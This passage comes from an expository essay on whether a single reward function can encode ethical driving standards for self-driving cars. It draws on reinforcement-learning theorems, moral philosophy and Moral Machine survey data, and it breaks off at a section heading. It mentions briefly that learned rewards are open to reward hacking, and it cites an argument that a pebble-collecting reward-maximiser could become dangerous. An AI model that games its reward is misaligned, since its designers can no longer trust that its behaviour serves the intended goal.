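Someone who favours a single reward could say that this counts against the constraint. It does seem odd for brisk driving to become acceptable because the car drives gently on other days, since that does not help a pedestrian it hits on a brisk day. If the limit were five injuries instead of four, the best policy would be to toss a coin between steady and brisk driving, for an average score of 9. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that constrained problems can require such random choices, and that the best policy may depend on where the car starts. A regulator responsible for a city's total injuries might still want such a limit.

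Designers can try to replace the limit with a penalty of λ points for each injury per million trips. In the example, steady driving scores higher than brisk driving if λ is above 1, and higher than cautious driving if λ is below 1.5. A penalty of 1.25 therefore leads to steady driving, as the limit does.

However, the right penalty depends on the traffic. Suppose a second city has longer roads, so slow driving takes longer, and the progress scores are 12, 8 and 3 with the same injuries as before. Steady driving now scores highest only if λ is between 2 and 2.5. With the old penalty of 1.25, brisk driving scores 4.5 and steady driving 3, so the car drives briskly and exceeds the limit. No single penalty works in both cities. Designers would have to recalculate the penalty whenever conditions changed, but they could leave the limit as it was.

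### A coin toss between two cyclists

Suppose a car must hit either a cyclist on its left or one on its right. Each would face the same risk of death if hit, and neither is to blame. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to hit the cyclist on the left every time. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem in 1967 about a benefit that only one of two people could receive.

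The expected reward of a coin toss is the average of its two results:

u(coin toss) = ½ u(hit left) + ½ u(hit right)

If hitting either cyclist scores −1, the coin toss also scores −1. If the designers make one result slightly better than the other, the coin toss scores less than the better result. No choice of scores puts the coin toss above both. A ranking that puts it above both violates independence, because it counts replacing a half chance of hitting the left cyclist with an equally bad half chance of hitting the right one as an improvement.

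If all the cars in a fleet run software that steers left when hitting a cyclist on either side would earn the same reward, then in 1,000 such emergencies they will hit the cyclist on the left every time. The total reward is the same as if they had hit 500 on each side.

Designers can answer the objection by treating the coin toss as part of the outcome. They add "choose by lot" to the list of actions and give it a bonus. Anyone can check whether the car chose by lot, so the bonus does not build the ethical verdict into the reward.

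But the size of the bonus determines how much extra risk of death the car will accept for the sake of fairness. Suppose the reward is −1 for a death and the bonus is b. Drawing lots then scores higher than hitting the cyclist who is less likely to die whenever the two cyclists' risks of death if hit differ by less than 2b. With a bonus of 0.01, the car would draw lots between a cyclist with a 50% risk and one with a 49% risk, which raises the expected number of deaths from 0.49 to 0.495. Some people would accept that increase for the sake of equal treatment, while others would say that a coin toss is of no value to the person who dies.

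### What happened before the danger

The standard in the earlier counterexample puts more of the danger on whoever ran a red light. It therefore ranks hitting a barrier, which endangers the passenger, above hitting a pedestrian in some cases and below it in others.

Such a ranking violates the axiom about time. Let A be hitting the barrier and B hitting the pedestrian. A must score higher than B after the car has run a red light, and lower after the pedestrian has crossed on red. But under the axiom, A's score minus B's equals u(A) − u(B) times a non-negative discount in both cases, so it cannot be positive in one case and negative in the other.

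As before, the remedy is to add fault to the state so that the reward can score the two cases differently. Bowling and colleagues, in the version of their theorem that covers designers, allow the reward to depend on things the designer observes but the car does not. The policy would still need the information about fault to act differently in the two cases.

Recording fault at a red light takes a single yes or no. Some standards need different information, and even ordinary ones can need some memory. Suppose a car in a shared street has to pass two obstacles, returning to its lane in between. It may pass both on the left or both on the right, but it should not weave, because pedestrians need to be able to predict where it will go. Each pass earns its own reward. "Left, left" and "right, right" together use the same four rewards as "left, right" and "right, left", so the two acceptable drives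 have the same average score as the two unacceptable ones and cannot both score higher than both of them. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example with this structure from earlier work by David Abel and others, and trace the problem to the same axiom.

Fairness between groups requires more memory. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a self-driving delivery truck that serves two large clients and aims to maximise deliveries to whichever client receives fewer. If the truck always does the same thing in the same state, it always picks the same client, and the other gets nothing. To serve both, it needs a record of its past deliveries. A car designed to spread risk fairly between cyclists and pedestrians would similarly need a running total of the risk it had imposed on each group.

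In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find a related problem with caution about risk. In their example, someone prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 points half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. Economists often describe this caution with a curved utility function, in which each extra point is worth slightly less than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a total that equals such a curved function of another Markov reward's total for every possible history. The new reward can only rescale the original total or add a constant to it.

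For a car, this means that a Markov reward cannot make the second near miss on a drive count for more than the first unless the state includes the number of near misses so far. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state can also fix the problem they describe with caution about risk.

Other standards depend on what could happen, even if it never does. For example, a rule might require that a car always be able to stop before reaching a child who might run out from behind a parked van. In any one known environment, designers can list the states in which the car could not stop in time and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward reproduces such a rule in every environment, unless the rule doesn't really depend on what is possible there. A speed that is safe on a dry road, for instance, is too high on ice. Designers can deal with ice by adding the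 road's grip to the state, but they have to anticipate each difference of this kind.

Adding facts to the state therefore answers most objections about history, at least in principle. It cannot help with a standard that distinguishes between two policies that behave identically in every situation that arises. One policy might mount the pavement in circumstances that never occur, but both earn the same total reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such distinctions from their definition of a goal.

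### Adding up several rewards

Designers often begin with several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected total of each reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies as the rule does only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also can.

This excludes lexical priority, limits on risk, judging a policy by its worst total, and counting how many targets it meets, except in special cases, such as when only one of the rewards affects the ranking.

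Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group has a utility function and that the group has one too. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose each reward represents the interests of one kind of road user. A single reward that combines them can give cyclists more weight than passengers, but it has to add their interests up. It cannot always put the worst-off road users first, which some theories of justice require.

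A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Deschamps and colleagues illustrate this with speed and comfort, and some invented scores show how it happens:

| Policy | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2 | 9 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | 9 | 2 |

Neither of the other policies beats the balanced one on both speed and comfort. With equal weights, however, the balanced policy scores 5 and the others score 5.5. With any other weights that add up to 1, it still scores 5, and one of the others scores more than 5.5. The balanced policy therefore never gets the highest weighted score, although someone who judged each policy by its lower score would choose it.

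Tossing a coin between the gentle and fast policies averages 5.5 for both speed and comfort, which is better than the balanced policy if only long-run averages matter. But on any one trip, a passenger would get either a very slow ride or a very uncomfortable one. Deschamps and colleagues distinguish between judging a policy by its long-run averages and judging it by individual trips. The two can lead to different choices unless the scores are combined by a weighted sum.

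All these results are about ranking every policy correctly. Making the right policy rank first is much easier. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The earlier reward of 1 for each right action does this, but specifying it requires already knowing which actions are right.

Skalse and Abate study the whole ranking of policies because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. This reason is strong for driving, because every trained policy will have faults, and a reward that ranks those faults wrongly may produce a car with the more dangerous ones.

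Their theorem therefore shows that some reasonable ways of combining several objectives cannot be expressed as a single Markov reward. It does not rule out that, for a given ethical standard, there is still a reward whose best policies are all permissible.

### Is reward enough?

In their 2021 paper "Reward is Enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their view, a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

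Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted combination is only one way to balance objectives, and that a single number cannot represent lexical priority. Silver and colleagues regard learning from several rewards as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

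Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger mathematical argument. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a single Markov reward can express only weighted combinations of objectives. The claim about attitudes to risk also needs qualifying, because caution about the total reward usually requires a state that records the total so far.

Silver and colleagues were writing about intelligence, however, and their claim could be true even if a single reward were not enough for ethics. They imagine a program that earns a point for each round pebble it collects and so learns to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues reply that such a program would also be dangerous. A car could likewise learn to perceive and predict extremely well while maximising a reward that ignores cyclists.

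Vamplew and colleagues also discuss self-driving cars, which have to limit travel time, energy use and possible harm to occupants, other people, animals and property. The engineers who set the trade-off between these objectives are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. If the objectives stay separate, other people can inspect and change the trade-off, and investigators can ask after a crash what the car would have done under a different one.

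These are good reasons to keep the scores separate, but they concern accountability, not what a reward can express. Designers who train a car on a weighted sum can still record each term, which would also help investigators. Changing the weights afterwards is harder because it generally means training the car again. Methods that learn policies for many sets of weights in advance avoid the retraining.

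The alternatives to a single Markov reward also have limits. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including several rewards, rules written in formal logic, and reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward. Some could express every objective the others could, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can train a policy on those in general. They conclude that no method is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques.

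### When a large enough weight exists

The clearest positive result comes from *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* by Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022). They start with a reward for the program's own goal and an ethical reward that penalises breaches of moral norms and gives points for praiseworthy actions. They prove that in a finite problem there is always a weight on the ethical reward large enough that every optimal policy is fully ethical and, among ethical policies, does best at the program's own goal. They also give a method for calculating the smallest such weight.

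Their example is a simple game in which a program finds rubbish blocking its way to work. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another traveller, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. Three policies matter for the calculation:

| Policy | Score for own goal | Ethical score | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside without regard for others | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
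| Never hit the other traveller | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Compared with the next most ethical policy, taking the rubbish to the bin scores 0.84 points lower on the program's own goal and 0.12 points higher on ethics. It therefore earns more total reward only if ethical points are given a weight above 7 (0.84 divided by 0.12). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight at 7.1, and a standard learning program then learned to use the bin.

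This result rests on the same reasoning as D/d. In a finite problem, at least one of the best policies never acts at random, and there are only finitely many policies of that kind. The smallest ethical difference between them is therefore greater than zero, so a large enough weight exists. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the weight only has to put the right policy on top, not rank all the others correctly.

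Applying the method to a real car would be difficult. The calculation requires the best available trade-offs between the two rewards, which are easy to find in a small game but not on a street with dozens of moving objects. The weight also depends on the environment, as the penalty did in the two cities. People still have to decide which actions are praiseworthy and by how much, so the reward includes some of their ethical judgements before optimisation begins.

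The proof also assumes that at least one policy fully satisfies the ethical standard. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set genuine moral dilemmas aside. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that if there are good reasons for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

Driving dilemmas can violate this assumption. In the earlier example, the car could hit two pedestrians, a cyclist or a barrier, and each action endangered someone. If the norm is only that the car must not endanger anyone, all three actions receive the same penalty. The car's other goals, such as arriving on time, then determine whom it endangers, however large the ethical weight is.

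## Arguments that moral considerations resist encoding

The theorems about rewards assume a ranking of the ways a car could drive, and several philosophers question that assumption. Morality may not provide a complete ranking, or it may provide one that nobody can turn into a formula. Even if someone could write the formula, it might be wrong for engineers to choose it on everyone else's behalf.

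### Judgement without a formula

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell describes virtue as a form of perception. A kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason alone. They also have to notice when something else matters more, such as when sparing one person's feelings would violate another's rights. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others, and that a good person has a single, complex sensitivity to what situations require.

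It is natural to suppose that such a person knows some general principles and applies them to the facts. McDowell's argument against this has two premises:

1. If a set of principles captured someone's moral outlook, applying it mechanically would always give results which that person accepted.
2. However carefully someone draws up the principles, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes that person as wrong, even though they have not changed their mind.

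It follows that no set of principles captures the outlook. If a reward is just another formula that a machine applies mechanically, no reward captures it either.

A rule that a car must leave 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist has exceptions. In a narrow lane, a cyclist may have stopped against the hedge to wave the car past with less room, and a child on a first bicycle may need much more. A designer can add both exceptions, but has no reason to think the list is then complete.

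McDowell gives little direct evidence for the second premise. He thinks it should be clear to anyone without a prejudice about rationality, and he cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. He responds at greater length to the objection that anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, stated or not. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who adds 2 each time, continues correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. A person can take any number of correct steps and still depart from the pattern later, so the correct steps don't prove that an inner rule is producing them.

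McDowell also rejects the idea that a virtuous person weighs reasons against each other. When courage requires someone to stay, he argues, the reason to stay "silences" the danger as a reason to leave, rather than outweighing it. In a weighted sum, by contrast, every term always counts. A car that earns points for progress still earns them while a child is lying in the road, although the penalty for hitting the child is far larger.

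Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, argues that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. Stopping to let a pedestrian cross is considerate on a narrow street, but on a road with two lanes in each direction it may draw the pedestrian into the path of an overtaking car. A reward function that gives a fixed number of points for giving way would therefore be wrong in at least one of these places.

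The best reply is that a reward need not be a principle anyone could state. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a street can combine in more than a billion ways, far too many for a designer to list, but a neural network fitted to people's judgements can respond to the combinations. It can assign a positive reward to giving way on one road and a penalty on another, or assign no reward to progress while a child is in the road. McDowell argues against a principle that could serve as the first line of a deduction, and the millions of numbers inside a network do not form such a principle.

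Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, compare hand-written rules with learning. Hand-written rules are easy to inspect, but they can contradict each other and may miss preferences that people hold but cannot put into words. Learning can pick up such preferences, but it needs a large number of examples, is open to reward hacking, and offers no guarantees.

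Wittgenstein's example explains why a network that agrees with people on 10,000 comparisons may still disagree with them on the next one. Success on varied new cases is strong evidence that the network will keep agreeing with people, but it is never proof, and a driving examiner has no better evidence about a learner.

Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons also object that a machine cannot act for moral reasons, even when it does the right thing. If they are right, the objection applies as much to a car that follows rules as to one trained by reward optimisation. It matters only if the standard for ethical decisions covers motives as well as conduct.

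### Options that nobody can rank

Suppose a town has to choose how its driverless cars will pass cyclists. If the cars wait until there is plenty of room, they frighten nobody but delay other drivers by a total of 180 minutes a day. If they pass close, they delay nobody but frighten 40 cyclists a day, without hitting any of them. Many people would say that neither option is better.

They might mean that the two are equally good. The small-improvement argument tests this:

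1. Neither the wide pass nor the close pass is better than the other.
2. An improved wide pass, with a delay of 179 minutes, is better than the original.
3. The improved wide pass is still not better than the close pass.
4. If the original wide pass and the close pass were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.

The two are therefore not equally good, although neither is better. Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of values that cannot be compared. Ruth Chang argues that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

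A single reward cannot reproduce these judgements. It gives each policy a number, and of two different numbers one is always larger. If the wide pass and the close pass score the same, taking one minute off the delay puts the wide pass ahead. (The completeness axiom rules out the possibility that Raz and Chang defend.)

The third premise is the weakest. Perhaps the improved wide pass really is better, and people can't tell because they compare fear with delay so roughly. Or perhaps "better" is a vague word, like "tall". If people are ignorant, there is a correct exchange rate between fear and delay, and the designers' job is to find it. Asking people won't easily settle which explanation is right, since they would hesitate over the same cases either way.

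The car still has to pass cyclists somehow, and *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) gives a reason to think it may use either pass. Brown imagines promising to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking them to Salisbury Cathedral. Suppose no sight is more impressive than the cathedral, although it and Stonehenge cannot be ranked against each other. The visitor has no complaint, because no other sight is better than the one they saw. Likewise, an option is among the best if no other option is better.

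This helps a designer who has to pick a number. Suppose people regard any rate from 2 to 10 minutes of delay per frightened cyclist as reasonable. The fear of 40 cyclists then counts for between 80 and 400 minutes. The actual delay of 180 minutes is within that range, so passing close and passing wide are both permissible, and any rate in the range leads to a permissible choice. At 5 minutes, for instance, the fear counts for 200 minutes, which is more than the delay, so the cars pass wide.

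The remaining dispute is whether a designer who picks a rate of 5 has thereby ranked the wide pass above the close one. Someone who becomes a teacher instead of a nurse need not think teaching is better, and the designer can likewise deny that the wide pass is better. But a career is a single choice, while the rate governs every pass the fleet makes. The cars pass wide when the delay is 199 minutes and close when it is 201, though nobody believes those two minutes matter so much.

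One clear advantage of any fixed rate is that it rules out a pair of switches that together leave the town worse off. Without a fixed rate, a town that treats every permissible change as open to it can switch from the improved wide pass to the close pass, and later from the close pass to the original wide pass. Each switch is permissible, but together they add a minute of delay and bring no benefit. Incomparability therefore means that a reward is more precise than the values behind it, but it does not show that the car drives wrongly.

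### Duties that are not amounts

A duty not to kill forbids a driver to kill anyone, but it does not require the driver to minimise the total number of killings. A reward, however, treats whatever it measures as an amount to raise or lower. It seems to follow that a car trained by reward will kill one person whenever that prevents two killings, which the duty forbids.

Suppose a lorry is about to run over two pedestrians. A driverless car could block it, but would hit and kill a cyclist on the way. If the reward is −1 for every death, staying out of the way scores −2 and blocking the lorry scores −1, so a car that maximises its reward will block the lorry and kill the cyclist.

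The standard reply is to consequentialise the duty, which means restating it as a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the procedure. We count whatever makes an action wrong, according to the theory, as a bad feature of its outcome, and rank the outcome of every permitted action above that of every forbidden one. For the car, the designers penalise only the deaths of people the car itself kills, not all deaths. Staying out of the way then scores 0 and blocking the lorry scores −1.

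Philosophers do this for different reasons. Douglas Portmore wants to keep the attractive idea that actions are right because of the outcomes we have reason to prefer, without accepting utilitarianism's conclusions. James Dreier argues that the two versions of a theory are the same view in different notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar has a practical reason that engineers share, which is that a duty in this form can be combined with probabilities.

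Critics object that killing a cyclist is a bad outcome because it is wrong, rather than wrong because it is a bad outcome. The objection matters for moral theory, but the car drives the same way whichever explanation is correct.

Some philosophers have suggested that every moral theory can be restated like this. Brown proves that this is false if restating a theory means finding one good that everyone should maximise. He shows that a theory can be restated exactly when it meets three conditions:

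- Agent neutrality: the same options are right for everyone who faces the same choice.
- No moral dilemmas: in every situation, at least one option is right.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the wrong one is never right in any situation where the right one is available.

The duty not to kill violates agent neutrality because it gives the car and the lorry driver different aims. Brown concludes from this that there is no single good for everyone to maximise. This is a problem for defenders of consequentialism but not for an engineer, because the engineer only needs a reward for the car.

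The condition about dilemmas affects every reward. Some people believe that when a car cannot avoid killing someone, everything it can do is wrong. A reward cannot express this, because some available action always scores highest. Brown finds such dilemmas implausible. Even if they exist, the car has to do something, so its conduct need not change. They would matter afterwards, when somebody decides whether the victim's family is owed an apology as well as an explanation.

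Brown illustrates a breach of dominance with a theory on which an action is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best available action would. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the best one, the cut-off drops to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right, although the one worth 100 is still available. No fixed scale can produce both verdicts. A car trained by reward can still comply with this theory, because the best option always meets the cut-off.

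Summing rewards over time causes a further difficulty, because some philosophers hold that it can be wrong to breach a duty once even to avoid breaching it twice later. Suppose a car's brakes are failing on a hill. It can stop now by steering into a cyclist and killing them, or carry on and kill two pedestrians at the bottom. Without discounting, a penalty of 1 for each death favours hitting the cyclist. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision and ten decisions a second, two deaths more than about seven seconds away count for less than one death now, so the car carries on. It would then appear to respect the duty, but only because the hill was long enough.

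### What a penalty does to a prohibition

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how an absolute duty not to lie becomes an infinite penalty on one's own lies. Infinite penalties cannot distinguish large risks from small ones, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three medicines that would each cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death has an infinite penalty, all three score minus infinity, and the theory permits the doctor to use any of them.

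A car would have the same problem. Every way of passing a cyclist carries some chance of killing them, so an infinite penalty for a death would make a safe gap score as badly as a dangerous one.

A large finite penalty avoids this, but it turns the prohibition into a trade-off. Suppose the reward deducts 1,000 points for driving into a person on the pavement. The car can avoid a collision that carries a 20-point penalty by mounting the pavement, where its sensors have detected a shape with a 1% chance of being a person. The expected penalty for mounting the pavement is 10 points, so the car does it. It would do so at any probability below 2%, or below 20% if the collision carried a 200-point penalty.

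*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) sets out three ways a strict prohibition could handle risk. It could forbid any action with the slightest chance of breaching it, but then a car could hardly move. It could forbid only actions that are certain to breach it, but it would never apply, because sensors never provide certainty. Or it could apply above some threshold, such as a 1% chance that a detected shape is a person. This threshold would stay at 1% however large the benefit of acting, whereas a large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty in the reward function.

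Thresholds have their own problem, which is that they can permit two actions separately but forbid them together. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of hitting a person, and the car makes two manoeuvres on one trip, each with a 0.6% chance. Each manoeuvre is permitted, but the chance that at least one of them hits someone is about 1.2%, so the same threshold applied to the whole trip forbids the pair. Huemer considers this paradoxical. Penalties avoid the problem, because if each manoeuvre is worth its expected penalty, so are both together.

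Defenders of absolute duties have answers. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that ordinary expected utility theory can accommodate such duties. Smith builds on *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), by Chad Lee-Stronach, and proposes keeping different kinds of value separate and ignoring sufficiently small risks. He judges whether a risk is small by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. A child running into the road outside a school would not be abnormal, however unlikely it is in any given second, so a car should not ignore the possibility. Smith's framework uses more than one number, so a single reward could at best approximate it.

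Replacing the penalty with a separate rule against driving at people would not remove the uncertainty. Someone would still have to decide how likely it must be that the shape is a person before the rule applies. Human drivers make the same decision without putting a number on it.

### When small harms stop counting

Smith also discusses the popular view that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a life. Many people who accept this view also believe that enough serious injuries could. Philosophers such as Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have defended combining these views, a position known as limited aggregation. In one version, a harm counts against another only if it is not too small by comparison. A broken wrist is too small to count against a death, but it can count against the loss of a leg, and the loss of a leg can count against a death.

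Suppose a manufacturer has three candidate driving policies. Compared with the present one, each would prevent a different kind of harm:

| Policy | Harm prevented each year | Value of preventing each harm | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 death | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 10 lost legs | 150 | 1,500 |
| C | 1,000 broken wrists | 2 | 2,000 |

A simple sum of the harms favours C. Limited aggregation excludes the wrist injuries because a death is at stake, and B then beats A. Suppose, however, that policy A needs a camera that older cars lack. For those cars, the most serious harm at stake is a lost leg, so the wrist injuries count again and C beats B. Removing A changes the choice from B to C, even though A would not have been chosen.

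No fixed scale can favour B over C when A is available and C over B when it is not, because a policy's score does not depend on which other policies are available. Limited aggregation therefore breaches Brown's dominance condition. Compared in pairs, the policies also form a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

Critics take the circle as evidence against limited aggregation. Defenders of limited aggregation reply that the circle reflects whose claims are competing. On their view, the wrists still matter in general but don't count against someone's life.

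A reward can follow limited aggregation if it also depends on which options are available. In the example, the designers could add up the harms prevented but ignore any harm less than a hundredth as bad as the worst one at stake. Two points is less than a hundredth of 1,000 but more than a hundredth of 150, so this formula gives B, then C, as limited aggregation requires. The formula does this without containing any ethical verdicts, so it is not just a list of correct answers.

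The formula works for a single choice, but training adds up the rewards from every step of a long drive, so many small harms can again outweigh a large one. If a car could prevent either one death now or 600 broken wrists in 600 separate incidents later, preventing the broken wrists would earn 1,200 points before discounting and outweigh preventing the death. To avoid this, the state would have to include a record of the worst harm at stake so far.

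Risk raises a question about limited aggregation itself, because nobody knows who will be hurt when the manufacturer chooses a policy. If a million people share the risks equally, policy A spares each of them a one-in-a-million chance of death, worth 0.001 points, and policy C spares each a one-in-a-thousand chance of a broken wrist, worth 0.002 points. We could judge the policies by these chances, in which case nobody's claim is too small to count and the simple sum is right, or by what will eventually happen to someone, in which case the broken wrists still don't count against a death. Much of ordinary driving consists of small risks spread over many people, so the strength of limited aggregation as an objection to a summed reward depends heavily on which way of judging is right.

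### Questions that should stay open

People disagree about how to balance harms, and they change their minds. A fixed reward function sets that balance in advance for everyone on the road. If the public is entitled to decide how to balance harms and to revise its decision later, engineers should not settle the matter by choosing weights. This argument could hold even if the engineers happened to choose the right weights.

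The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task in aligning AI with human values is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept, rather than to identify the true moral theory. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued against aligning AI systems with preferences. They proposed that the people affected negotiate standards suited to each system's social role. For a self-driving car, those would be standards for a driver, which societies already negotiate when they write traffic law.

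Learning from people's answers does not by itself solve the problem because, as Tennant and colleagues point out, judgements of whether a system acted rightly vary by person, time and context. They leave open who should choose the values and suggest that a system's user could specify them explicitly.

That may suit a personal assistant, but a car's user is not the only person at risk. In the earlier example with three actions, a passenger weight above 1.67 sent the car into the cyclist (0.5 expected deaths) instead of the barrier (0.3). Suppose that in 100 such emergencies, 70 passengers have set their own weight at 2 and 30 have left it at 1. Expected deaths would total 70 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.3 = 44, compared with 30 if every car used a weight of 1. Cyclists, who had no say in the setting, would account for 35 of the 44.

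A defender of rewards can reply that every car on the road is already driven according to some provisional answer to the question, whether it follows rules or has a human driver. A driver who passes close to cyclists has chosen an answer without consulting anyone. The weights in a written reward are at least explicit, so a parliament or regulator can publish them, debate them and order a change. Retraining need not take long, since the Tartu networks took eight to ten days each, although checking a new policy for use on public roads would take far longer.

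This answer depends on the institutions around the car. The objection stands if the manufacturer keeps the weights secret or if nobody has the power to change them. It also stands if the reward is updated continuously from people's reactions, because the balance would then shift without anyone having decided that it should.

### Which rewards the arguments affect

| Argument | Rewards affected | Rules and human drivers |
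|---|---|---|
| Judgement cannot be codified | Hand-written rewards | Affects rules even more, but not human drivers |
| Some options cannot be ranked | Every single reward, as a description of our values | Both still have to choose |
| Every option may be wrong | Every single reward, as a verdict on the action | Both still have to do something |
| Prohibitions should not bend | Every reward with finite penalties | Both need a threshold for uncertain cases |
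| Small harms should not add up to a death | Rewards with a fixed price for each harm | Affects any rule based on fixed prices |
| Moral questions should stay open | Rewards that the public cannot inspect or change | Affects both |

The arguments that apply to any reward expressed as a single number mostly concern what that number can represent. A car may act permissibly even if its reward ranks two options that have no true ranking, or rates one of several wrong options as best. The argument about prohibitions is an exception because it concerns the car's behaviour. If the penalty for breaking a prohibition is finite, the car will break it whenever the possible gain is large enough. Someone who believes the prohibition must hold however large the gain has a reason to want a separate rule.

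The replies in defence of rewards also conflict, because the reply to McDowell relies on a learned reward, which can follow judgements that nobody can state, while the reply about public control relies on a written reward, whose weights everyone can read. Designers can combine the two, but the public can then inspect only the written part, and McDowell's objection still applies to that part.

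## Do people's judgements about driving dilemmas fit a single scale?

A reward fitted to people's judgements can work only if one set of scores matches those judgements reasonably well. Researchers can test this by asking people to choose between pairs of accidents, giving each accident a score, and checking how often people choose the one with the better score.

The simplest scale gives each possible victim a value and adds up the values of everyone the car would spare. If this predicts people's judgements badly, a more complicated scale may do better, such as one that also accounts for whether a pedestrian crossed on red. But no scale can match someone who prefers a first accident to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Even if each person follows a consistent scale, those scales may differ too much for a single one to describe everybody.

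### Forty million choices

Most of the data comes from the Moral Machine, a website whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors see a self-driving car with failed brakes and choose which of two groups it kills. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including a girl, a pregnant woman, a criminal and a dog, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. The site collected about forty million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. People generally preferred cars to endanger fewer lives rather than more, animals rather than people, and older people rather than younger ones, according to *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*.

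Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested how much a simple scale misses. They used about 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted each model to 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%.

| Model | What it uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Whether the car must swerve to save the group, and whether the group is crossing illegally | 63.0% |
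| Values only | The sum of a fixed value for each character | 71.9% |
| Values and rules | Both of the above | 75.6% |
| Extended model | Values, rules and many added principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | All the facts about both groups, with no fixed formula | 76.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Always predicting the majority's answer to the same dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, though this figure is slightly too high because it is calculated from the same answers it predicts. Just under one choice in five went against the majority, and no model can predict those choices from the dilemma alone. A model that adds up values achieves 21.9 of the possible 30.4 percentage points of improvement over guessing, and one that also includes the two rules achieves 25.6.

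The neural network has more than 3,000 adjustable numbers and the model of values and rules has 22, but the network is right only 1.2 percentage points more often. Agrawal and colleagues looked for the dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, to find out what the simpler model left out.

Many of these dilemmas involved a car heading for a person who was crossing illegally, with an animal in the other lane. The simpler model subtracts points for the illegal crossing and for swerving, and these penalties together outweigh the difference in value between a person and an animal. In one such case, it predicted that about 70% of respondents would choose to kill the person, but only 30% of the 2,541 respondents did. A single scale can correct this error by adding a large bonus for any group made up of people, which cancels out when there are people on both sides.

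Another error involved children. Suppose the car must hit either a girl or an old woman, and then suppose the same younger woman joins each side. On a scale that adds up values, her presence makes no difference:

[v(girl) + v(woman)] − [v(old woman) + v(woman)] = v(girl) − v(old woman)

The younger woman did make a difference when the girl's side was crossing illegally. People held the crossing against that side more if an adult was with the girl, perhaps because an adult should have known better. In a follow-up experiment with new participants, Agrawal and colleagues found this effect in three of the four comparisons where they had predicted it.

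Designers could deal with this too by adding a term for children who cross illegally without an adult. The finding refutes a plain sum of values, but a single scale can still work if the score depends on the whole group.

A scale that fits the data closely can also reproduce errors in the data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% result as noise and trust the neural network's prediction, which was about 17%, over the recorded answers.

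### Different scales for different people

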